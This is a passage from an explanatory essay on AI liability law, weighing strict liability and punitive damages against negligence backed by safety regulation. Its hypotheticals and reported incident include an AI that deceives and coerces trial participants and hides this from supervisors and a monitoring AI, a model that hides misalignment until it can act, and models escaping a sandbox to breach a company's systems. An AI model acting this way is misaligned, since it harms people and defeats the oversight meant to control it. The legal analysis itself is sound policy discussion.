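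Weil used to advocate carbon taxes and considered a similar tax on AI developers. But a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can reliably measure that danger before release. Climate damage is also nearly impossible to trace to one emitter, whereas he expects victims of AI to know which system hurt them. That is plausible for the biological attack if the attacker used a hosted model, but much less so for the market collapse.

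Negligence law deals with only part of the danger. A plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and for some AI failures nobody knows of such a precaution. Courts also consider a narrow set of choices. When a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether his trip was worth making or whether he could have taken a smaller car. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) expects courts to treat AI cases the same way, so that a developer would rarely have to justify building a model at all, or releasing it now instead of waiting six months for better ways to inspect it. Under strict liability, the developer would also pay for harm that followed from those choices. Weil adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, whereas under negligence they need only adopt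 established ones.

Under strict liability, the families would still have to prove causation. On causation, Weil wants courts to judge foreseeability in general terms. A developer can foresee that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) may hurt people, even if the developer cannot predict how. Courts already hold defendants liable for a foreseeable type of harm that comes about in an unexpected way, but they have wide discretion over how broadly to define the type.

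Even with these changes, the law would not cover losses too large for any developer or insurer to pay, and Weil believes these losses make up most of the expected harm from AI. This can be true even if disasters are very unlikely, because the losses would be so large. But the claim is empirical, and someone who thinks such disasters are a million times less likely than Weil does could accept the rest of the argument and conclude that the extra damages should be close to zero.

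Since nobody can collect damages after such a disaster, Weil would have courts award punitive damages for the risk of one in cases where the developer can still pay. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive a hundredth of that, $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

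### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

Weil would base strict liability on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. He told Filan that courts could extend the rule to training and releasing AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals. He said this would be a modest step, but that courts are unlikely to take it unless someone first persuades them of the danger. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes the same proposal under the doctrine's older name.

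In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), Renee Henson, a law professor at the University of Missouri, works through the legal test for strict liability one factor at a time. The six factors come from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that most courts follow on this question. A plaintiff needs more than one factor, but not all six.

Her example, a program that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, is far from a frontier model. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that the program predicted how much patients would cost instead of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it chose. The last column of the table applies the same factors to the developer in the biological attack.

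| Factor | Henson on the hospital program | The developer in the biological attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of some harm | Met: patients miss care that can prevent illness and death | Disputed, because experts disagree about the probability |
| Harm likely to be great | Met: such programs assess about 200 million Americans a year | Met |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Met: a correction removed 84 percent of the measured bias, but not the rest | Arguable: safeguards sometimes fail even when a developer has been careful |
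| Activity is uncommon | Doubtful: the programs are widespread, though few patients know about them | Few companies train such models, but a great many people use them |
| Place is unsuitable | Not met, except perhaps in hospitals that treat mostly Black patients | Hard to apply to software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Probably not met | Difficult, if judges see AI as socially useful |

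Henson concludes that strict liability suits the hospital program because the risk is high, the harm is severe and reasonable care does not remove the risk. To show the severity, she estimates 175 deaths, worth about $761 million, among the patients in one study. The estimate is unreliable because she assumes that a tenth of the patients wrongly passed over died, and she misreads a statistic to get the number passed over. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Henson treats the difference as the share of all Black patients who missed out on care.

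Her legal argument doesn't depend on that number. Courts usually apply negligence rather than strict liability if reasonable care could remove the risk. Judge Richard Posner took this approach in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so he refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He added that making a product is not abnormally dangerous merely because the product becomes dangerous after it leaves the maker's control. The developer in the biological attack would cite that point, since a customer made its model dangerous.

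The same defence would be weaker if a model did the damage while still in development. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face reported a breach of its systems, which turned out to have been carried out by two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had got out of the environment meant to contain them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the incident to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English burst-reservoir case from which the American doctrine grew. English courts have since confined *Rylands* to isolated escapes from land, so it may be less useful to victims in England than in the United States.

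For AI, Henson would drop the test's factors about common use and place, and add one for harm that even a careful developer could not have foreseen. A court that found such harm could apply strict liability on that factor alone. This conflicts with the newer Restatement (Third), which requires a *foreseeable* and highly significant risk. Weil's description of the danger fits the newer rule better, because a developer can foresee that its models may cause serious harm even if it can't foresee the particular failure.

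Neither version of the test would help the investors in the market collapse. Henson limits her proposal to injuries to people, land and personal property, which excludes purely economic losses. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because AI benefits people who never pay its developer. Weil replies that governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

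### Weil's formula

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages that one injured person should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award. N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share.

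EP and EA are elasticities that measure how far precautions against the smaller, compensable harms also reduce the risk of disaster. EP is the elasticity for this plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average for all the compensable harms. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.

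Suppose a medical system injures some patients by deceiving them and others by misreading handwriting, and the two kinds of injury cost the same in total. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1 and precautions against misreading have an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. A deceived patient receives five times as much in punitive damages as a patient with an equal injury from misreading. But the elasticities only divide the money between plaintiffs, so the total would still be N even if none of the precautions against the small injuries did much to prevent the disaster.

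Weil is inconsistent about how to calculate CT, and the choice can change the award a thousandfold. He defines it as an *expected* amount, but suggests that a jury could find it by adding up the harm the system actually did, as he does in his clinical-trial example. The two methods agree only if the smaller incident was certain to happen. If the trial had only a 10 percent chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award would have had an expected cost to the developer of $200 million when it released the system, a tenth of the expected harm.

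To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so N is $10 million. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a related incident that injures 100 people, with $100,000 in harm to each. Such an incident is the only compensable harm the model can cause, so the elasticities cancel out.

| | CT as expected harm | CT as actual harm |
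| --- | --- | --- |
| CT | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Punitive damages for each plaintiff | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Punitive damages for the incident | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Expected cost to the developer at release | $10 million | $10,000 |

Only the first method makes the developer's expected cost equal to the expected harm. To achieve Weil's aim, courts must therefore award $10 billion in punitive damages for each such incident, a thousand times the compensation.

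The rarer the incident, the larger the award has to be, and this brings back the judgment-proof problem. Let p be the probability of the disaster, H its cost, q the probability of the related incident, and A the most that the developer can pay. The incident must carry pH / q, and the developer faces the full charge only if that is no more than A. Rearranged, the condition is

q / p ≥ H / A

If a disaster would cause $10 trillion in harm and the developer can pay $50 billion, the incident must be at least 200 times as likely as the disaster. For human extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, it must be at least 1.6 million times as likely. Weil conceded to Filan that if a system had, say, a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the award would be too large to collect. Insurance might not raise the amount a developer can pay by much, because several states, including California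 and New York, forbid insurers to pay punitive damages.

In almost every state, nobody can sue for the value of a life to the person who lost it. Relatives can sue only for their own losses, and the estate only for what the person suffered before death. A quick and painless extinction would cause no suffering beforehand and leave no relatives, so a court that applied these rules literally would set damages at zero. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he recommends that states amend their wrongful-death statutes to count the value of life to the victim.

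### Malice, ratios and strangers to the lawsuit

The requirement of malice or recklessness would block Weil's damages in most cases. The developer in the clinical trial, for example, might have been merely careless, or not careless at all. Weil replies that the main purpose of punitive damages is to add deterrence where compensation deters too little, which can happen whatever the defendant's state of mind. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s about defendants who often avoid being sued. Weil admits that courts did not follow their advice and says nobody should expect them to follow his.

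He thinks legislation is more likely to work. A legislature can drop the malice requirement and announce the new rule before the first incident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. The timing matters because the expectation of paying changes a developer's behaviour. But he told Filan that statutes reforming tort law almost always make suing harder. He hopes public alarm will one day put banning or pausing AI development on the political agenda, and that making developers pay for harm will look moderate by comparison.

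The Constitution limits punitive damages, however, and a state legislature can't override it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer who had caused a fatal crash, leaving him exposed to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Utah courts awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The ratio in the clinical-trial example is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the 100 participants would collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion in expected harm.

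Weil acknowledges the problem but points out that some precedents support high ratios. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims far more. The lead opinion borrowed an example of what Weil would call a near miss, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and happens to break only a pair of glasses. A jury could award the price of the glasses in compensation and thousands of dollars to punish him.

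*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle than the ratio. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged it to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court also said that the potential harm its earlier decisions allowed juries to consider was potential harm to the plaintiff.

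Weil's formula, by contrast, sets the award by adding up losses that would mostly fall on people outside the lawsuit. A plaintiff could argue that *Philip Morris* concerned smokers who could bring their own suits, whereas the victims of an uninsurable disaster never could. She could also argue that the developer would have a full chance to dispute the risk at trial. Those are fair distinctions, but to accept them the Court would have to narrow a rule that on its face forbids the calculation.

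Weil told Filan that a statute might satisfy due process by giving developers fair warning. A statute would help with the concern about warning, but the plaintiff would still be collecting for strangers' losses. Weil's proposal to divert a portion of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety may be more useful here. A legislature could go further and replace all of the punitive damages with a civil penalty payable to the state, so that no plaintiff collected for strangers' losses. The penalty would still have to comply with the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and it would no longer be tort law in the ordinary sense.

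### Can juries estimate a one-in-a-million risk?

Juries have little experience of AI catastrophes, so Weil suggests that experts estimate N by examining the particular ways a model could cause one. For each way, they would use tests to estimate the chance that the model is *able* to do it, and then the chance that it *would* if able. If those chances were one in 100 and one in 10,000, the probability of a catastrophe happening that way would be one in a million. The experts would then multiply each probability by the harm involved and add up the results. The total would be a minimum for N, because they may have overlooked some of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

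The jury must also judge what the developer should have thought at release, even though it now knows that the clinical trial went wrong and the system was misaligned. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Weil would let experts use the incident to identify the relevant scenarios, but not to raise their estimates of the probabilities.

He told Filan that juries' risk estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't systematically biased, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award it can expect. Bias is harder to avoid when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose the true risk is one in a million, nine juries in ten find exactly that, and the tenth finds one in a thousand. The average estimate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. An award a thousand times too large would bankrupt almost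 any developer, and since the developer could pay no more than its assets, this limit would happen to cancel some of the error.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that leaves juries less discretion. It uses a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and punitive damages would rise steeply with the number of items an incident matched. Weil considers the formula's weights arbitrary and thinks many items, such as whether a system was improving itself, don't have yes-or-no answers. He would welcome a simpler formula than his own if someone could show that it tracked the risk.

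Weil's best reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator deciding how strict to be must also estimate it, before anything has gone wrong. But a regulator can require a precaution on a rough judgment that the danger is serious, without deciding whether the risk is one in a million or one in 10,000. Weil's damages require that decision, because the award would be 100 times larger at the higher risk.

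### Disasters without warning

Early punitive damages depend on smaller incidents happening before the disaster, or at least on developers believing that such incidents are likely. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the damages he proposes would not work for a danger that gave no such warning. A capable system might behave well until it could do enormous harm and get away with it. Courts would then have no smaller case in which to award punitive damages against its developer.

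Weil gave Filan reasons to still expect warnings. A misaligned system might care only about a short-term goal, such as finishing the clinical trial, and not mind getting caught afterwards. A more ambitious one that expected its developer to retrain it might act too early and fail. Even if one model gave no warning, a slightly different one might. His proposal doesn't need many incidents to work, and in principle it needs none, if developers fear the damages enough to prevent them all. The breach at Hugging Face is some evidence that models can escape control without causing a catastrophe.

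But Weil's proposal works for a near miss only if somebody has a claim. If the police arrest the bioterrorist before he releases anything, the model may have come close to helping kill 2,000 people, but nobody has been injured and so nobody can sue. Small crashes caused by trading agents might well come before the large market collapse, but the losses would be purely economic, so most investors could not sue over those either. Charging developers for these near misses would require a new kind of claim or a public penalty.

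Developers might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the risk of disaster. For example, they could train a model not to tell the kinds of lies that people notice, but leave it just as willing to deceive when the stakes were high. Weil told Filan that this worries him, and his formula is meant to remove the incentive to do it. If the developer in the illustrative case makes the related incident ten times rarer but leaves the risk of disaster unchanged, the correct award for an incident rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the expected charge stays at $10 million.

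This works only while the developer can pay. A developer with $50 billion can lose only that much to a $100 billion award, so its expected charge falls by half. If it makes the incident ten times rarer again, the charge falls to $500,000, and if it eliminates the incident, the charge disappears although the risk of disaster has not changed. The jury would also have to know how rare the incident had become. If the jury used the harm actually done as CT, suppressing incidents would reduce the developer's expected charge from the start, because the award for each one would not rise as they became rarer.

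Weil sees no strong reason to think that developers can separate small harms from large ones that neatly, but he would want other policies in case they can. He concedes that a foreign developer with no assets in the country could ignore a judgment, and that governments are often immune from suit and respond weakly to damages even when they can be sued. For developers who don't believe in the danger, he would require insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would have to price the risk before release.

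## The case for negligence law backed by safety regulation

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that lawsuits should fill the gap until safety regulation arrives and support it afterwards. If they had to choose between regulation and tort law, they would probably choose regulation. Weil's 2024 essay on liability, written three months later as a reply, gives lawsuits a larger role. In 2026 Ramakrishnan published a much longer defence of a position similar to the 2024 paper's. He would keep negligence as the main liability rule, let courts make it easier to prove, and have officials or independent experts check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt.

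### Lawsuits as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits alongside regulation. A regulator has to update its rules before a new danger causes harm, while a court can judge each case on its facts afterwards. Companies can also lobby one agency more easily than the courts of fifty states. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks a rarely enforced rule risks victims' claims as well as fines. Because obeying the rules is not normally a complete defence, companies have a reason to do more than the rules require.

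But they did not think lawsuits could be the main safeguard. A company can't pay more than it has, and judges sometimes limit liability that they consider enormous or indeterminate. Election interference does serious damage without injuring anyone who could easily sue. Most claims settle, so courts would seldom decide what care a developer owes.

They also worried about which companies liability would deter. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, each with an expected harm of $100 million, but they estimate that harm at $20 million, $60 million, $100 million, $140 million and $180 million. If a release is worth $50 million to each, only the first company, which most underestimated the danger, goes ahead. A rule requiring all five to take the same precautions would not depend on their estimates.

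Weil replied that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that train them. Some of their rules would be too strict and others too lax, so society would give up more innovation for each reduction in risk. He also doubted that any rulebook could make arbitrarily capable models safe, short of banning models above some level of capability.

Weil accepted regulation for harms that liability can't cover. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta liable for that. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether to rely more on liability or on regulation. They also differed over strict liability. Weil favoured it, while van der Merwe and colleagues thought the right mix of strict liability and negligence needed more study.

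### Benefits to outsiders

By 2026 Ramakrishnan had come to favor negligence. He objects to strict liability mainly because developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while collecting only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one user learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay for the theft merely because it released a model that teaches well.

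The same problem affects how a developer trains its model to answer ordinary questions, such as how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Suppose answering such questions earns the developer $1 million a year, gives the public another $20 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for, and leads to $5 million of harm from overdoses. Society gains $16 million overall. But under strict liability the developer loses $4 million by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence it can keep answering, as long as courts agree that this is reasonable.

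Weil wants governments to subsidise the outside benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer given a general subsidy would still refuse the medicine question, because each answer would still lose money. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances. He doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could run it for a technology with so many uses.

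Weil reasonably responds that excusing developers from paying for part of the harm is also a badly targeted subsidy. He also expects liability mostly to push developers towards safeguards that reduce usefulness only a little. If a $300,000 check on the medicine questions prevented nine-tenths of the overdoses, the developer could add it, pay for the remaining $500,000 of harm and still make $200,000, so it would keep answering. How much useful activity strict liability suppresses therefore depends on how well safeguards can separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

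A legislature could limit strict liability for extreme harms to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing new pathogens could plausibly count as one, but he thinks the boundary would often be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, one that finds flaws in sophisticated software is less dangerous, and one that finds flaws in simple software is less dangerous still. A court would have to weigh each capability's risks against its value to decide where strict liability should begin, and courts already make that comparison under negligence law. Once many models can attack networks, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers.

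This objection is much weaker for the biological attack than for the medicine questions. Few people lose anything when a model refuses to guide a stranger through making a pathogen, though such refusals can hinder legitimate disease research. California's legislators have already drawn a workable line by singling out expert-level help with CBRN weapons in SB 53. The objection keeps most of its force for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

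### Care when a disaster would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives when a developer could not pay for the harm. Suppose a developer can release a model in one of two ways. The safer way carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss, and the more profitable way carries a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion loss. The developer's assets are below $1 trillion, so either disaster would ruin it. Under strict liability, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing.

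Shavell made the general point in 1986. Ramakrishnan adds a numerical example in a footnote, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The developer can choose among basic, advanced and comprehensive safety regimes. Ramakrishnan does not work out the last two columns of the table, but they follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society, including precautions | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
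| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one, because it can never lose more than $5 billion.

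Under negligence, the developer's choice depends on which safety regime the court requires. If the court requires the advanced regime, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing after a disaster, or choose the basic regime and face an expected cost of $60 million. It therefore chooses the advanced regime, which halves the risk compared with strict liability.

But a court applying Hand's formula should require the comprehensive regime, because the extra $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. Complying would cost the developer $200 million, while the basic regime would still cost it $60 million in expectation, so it would choose the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. In this example, negligence improves the developer's behaviour only if the court requires less care than it should.

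Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stricter regimes, depending on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. That can't be right for the comprehensive regime. A developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million, so a rule that only takes its assets after a disaster can't persuade it to spend $200 million. If the basic regime is sure to count as careless, the advanced regime is cheaper than the basic one only when the jury is more than 60 percent likely to clear a developer that adopted it.

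Richer developers behave differently, and the next table shows how large a developer's assets must be before each stricter regime becomes its cheapest choice.

| Liability rule | Advanced regime | Comprehensive regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | $8 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive regime | $8 billion | $30 billion |
| Negligence, if the court requires only the advanced regime | $4 billion | Never |

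When the court sets the right standard, only developers with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion choose differently under negligence than under strict liability. When it sets the standard too low, developers with between $4 billion and $8 billion take better care under negligence, but all those with more than $37.5 billion take worse care, because under strict liability they would have chosen the comprehensive regime.

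Negligence therefore has only a small advantage in this example, because the comprehensive regime leaves a 0.1 percent risk, for which a careful developer would pay under strict liability but not under negligence. The advantage would grow if the best precautions left more risk. If they left a 0.4 percent risk, a developer would need $150 billion before strict liability made the comprehensive regime worthwhile, but still only $30 billion under negligence. Frontier AI could well be such a case, since even the best safeguards may leave a lot of risk.

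Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell the executives that following best practice may save the company from ruin. Strict liability removes that argument, and Ramakrishnan expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence to people who may worry less about risk. This is plausible, though he offers no evidence of how much such advice changes decisions.

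A regulator with the power to block the release until the developer adopted the comprehensive regime could solve the problem more directly. A developer with $5 billion would then comply whenever the release was worth more than $200 million to it, even though it could not pay for a disaster. But the regulator would have to know which regime was needed.

### Can it be negligent to release a model at all?

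Weil argues that negligence law seldom reaches the decision to build or release a model. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that negligence law has "no purchase" on harms from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent.

Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can just as naturally be called careless as doing too much of a dangerous activity. Courts have sometimes treated similar decisions as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if a club can't play cricket somewhere without substantial risk to others, it should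 not play there at all.

Judges keep some choices away from juries. They would not let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Ramakrishnan argues that this is because society accepts this sort of risk from drivers, and he does not expect it to accept the release of a dangerous AI system so readily. A developer that told a jury it could not prevent its model's behaviour would risk punitive damages for releasing the model anyway.

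He found no case in which a developer had tried that defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps to make it safe. But this is an early case about one death, and it is weak evidence of how a developer would defend itself after a catastrophe that nobody had known how to prevent.

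The older cases don't settle the matter either. The rule in *Lance* covers a drug that nobody should take, whereas a frontier model may be useful to hundreds of millions of people and also carry a tiny chance of disaster. The cricket club won its case because the chance of hitting someone was so small. Lord Reid said that the seriousness of the possible injury mattered as well as its likelihood, which would help the victims of an AI catastrophe, but the jury would still have to decide whether, say, a one-in-a-million risk outweighed the model's benefits.

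Ramakrishnan's reply does not refute Weil's narrower argument that, even if courts review the decision to release, a developer that passes the review has no financial reason to reduce the remaining risk.

### Proving carelessness and causation

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted a model strict-liability bill, has a more practical objection to negligence law. It argues that victims can't prove what went wrong because developers make their design, training and safety decisions in private.

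Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule is meant to deal with this. It extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that does not normally happen without it. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction, such as a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, violating a clear public expectation about safety, or acting against its developer's intentions. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

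In the biological attack, the developer had trained its model to refuse help with weapons, and the model helped anyway. That fits the definition based on the developer's intentions, so the families might reach a jury without any internal documents. But Ramakrishnan designed the rule mainly for egregious failures, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. He also thinks judges may need to screen many misuse claims strictly so that developers don't withdraw useful abilities. He does not say how judges should treat a case like this one.

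Safety regulation would also help victims, who may struggle to find expert witnesses. Much of the expertise is inside AI companies, and Ramakrishnan believes many outside specialists have friends or former colleagues at those companies, or own shares in them.

Weil's argument about causation is harder to answer. Under negligence, the families must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, the families must prove that the test would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Nobody can establish this by examining the model's inner workings.

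The causation formula from the biological attack example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the attacker had a 25 percent chance of success with the model as released, a 15 percent chance with the model a careful developer would have released, and a 5 percent chance with no model. The probability that the model made the difference is (25 − 5) / 25, or 80 percent, so the families win under strict liability. The probability that the developer's carelessness made the difference is (25 − 15) / 25, or 40 percent, so they lose under the usual negligence rule.

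Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the usual rule when it would prevent a whole class of deserving plaintiffs from winning. If a manufacturer fails to print a warning, many courts presume that the victim would have obeyed one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after government doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi held that when an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it.

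An earlier case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), went even further. A ship's captain did not turn back for a seaman who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, although no one could show that a search would probably have saved him. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would be less generous about causation under strict liability, because they would not have heard evidence of the defendant's fault, though he calls this speculative.

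A judge who reasoned like Calabresi would probably let the families' case go to a jury. But these decisions concerned one patient and one sailor, while the families' claim could reach $20 billion. As van der Merwe and colleagues observed, judges sometimes look for ways to limit liability on that scale. A developer therefore could not be sure it would lose, which weakens deterrence.

### How voluntary standards define reasonable care

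Negligence law also needs a standard to measure developers against. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already supply part of one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has published a framework for managing AI risks. In 2023 several leading developers promised the White House they would share information about dangerous capabilities and help develop common standards, and the agreement named the NIST framework as an example. A company that has publicly accepted both the danger and the standard will find it harder to persuade a jury that the standard was unreasonable.

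Their main example comes from a 2024 supplement to the framework, which suggests that developers prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Many developers did not appear to have one. Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies were probably already breaching their duty of care. They rely on *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about tugs without working radios, to argue that it would be no excuse if rivals had no plan either.

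Neither NIST's framework nor the tugboat case legally requires a developer to have a plan for halting a release. NIST leaves developers free to decide how to apply its framework, and the case decided only that following common practice is not a complete defence. A jury could treat the missing plan as evidence of carelessness, but the victims would still have to show that it contributed to their injuries. A plan would have changed nothing if the developer never realised that its model could help make a pathogen. But if its own tests had revealed the danger and nobody had the authority to stop the launch, the missing plan could decide the case.

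Binding rules give courts a firmer standard for judging negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a company breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. So regulation can help victims even if the regulator never acts.

The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring developers to keep records. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document their evaluations and their attempts to make the models misbehave. The EU's AI Office can demand these documents, but the Act does not give victims the same right. After the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, Kierans and colleagues thought it unclear whether victims could get the documents. The disclosure orders in the new Product Liability Directive should help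 victims who have been physically injured.

### The incentive not to look

Kierans and colleagues believe thorough records protect responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good documentation of safety decisions can substantially reduce an operator's liability. Ramakrishnan, however, expects liability to discourage developers from creating such records. A company that tests for a danger may create proof that its model can cause harm, which helps victims show causation, and proof that it knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages.

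Both can be right, because the effect of a record depends on what the company finds and what it does next. A record that the company found a flaw and fixed it is a strong defence, but if the company released the model without fixing the flaw, the same record is strong evidence for a plaintiff. The company doesn't know before a test which position it will be in. It will therefore be keenest to look for flaws it expects to fix cheaply, and most reluctant to look for those that might force it to abandon a product.

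Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face the same temptation, but federal agencies can order them to test their products or report dangers. AI developers in the United States face much less of this pressure, although California and New York now require some disclosure. Ramakrishnan argues that the temptation also does more damage in AI, because the public depends on developers themselves to find out what their models can do.

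In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability for certain risks might help, since a record of carelessness matters less when the victim doesn't have to prove it. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence of fault would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become even more damaging, because under strict liability the victim needs little else to win.

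He applies this to open-weight models, which are harder to trace after an attack. Under either negligence or strict liability, a developer can reduce its expected liability by releasing a model in the form that leaves less evidence, even if that form is more dangerous. A jury applying negligence might find that choice itself careless, but strict liability has no such check, so a developer could be better off with the riskier release.

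Lawsuits also reveal information. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before a competitor. Some scholars prefer negligence because plaintiffs who must prove fault have to investigate how a company made its decisions. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages it has to pay. But he gives this little weight as a reason to make plaintiffs prove fault, because those who want punitive damages will look for evidence of fault under any rule.

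Information that emerges in court also comes after the injury. It may improve the next model, but it can't prevent the first disaster.

### What regulators would add

Liability can even make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Suppose a developer with $50 billion has caused $100 billion of harm and expects to lose in court. If it does nothing, the victims will take everything and its shareholders will get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model, with a 10 percent chance of earning $80 billion and a 90 percent chance of losing all it has left. On average the gamble loses $37 billion. But if it succeeds, the company will have $130 billion, and the shareholders will keep $30 billion after the victims are paid. The shareholders therefore gain $3 billion on average, while the victims can expect $10 billion instead of $50 billion.

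Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in this position would race even faster towards superhuman AI. Negligence law reduces the temptation somewhat, because the developer might still win its case and would not want to look reckless while the jury decides. A government bailout would not necessarily remove the temptation, since the executives could expect to lose their own money and standing if the company failed.

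He lists four ways in which legislatures could change the liability rules to counter these incentives.

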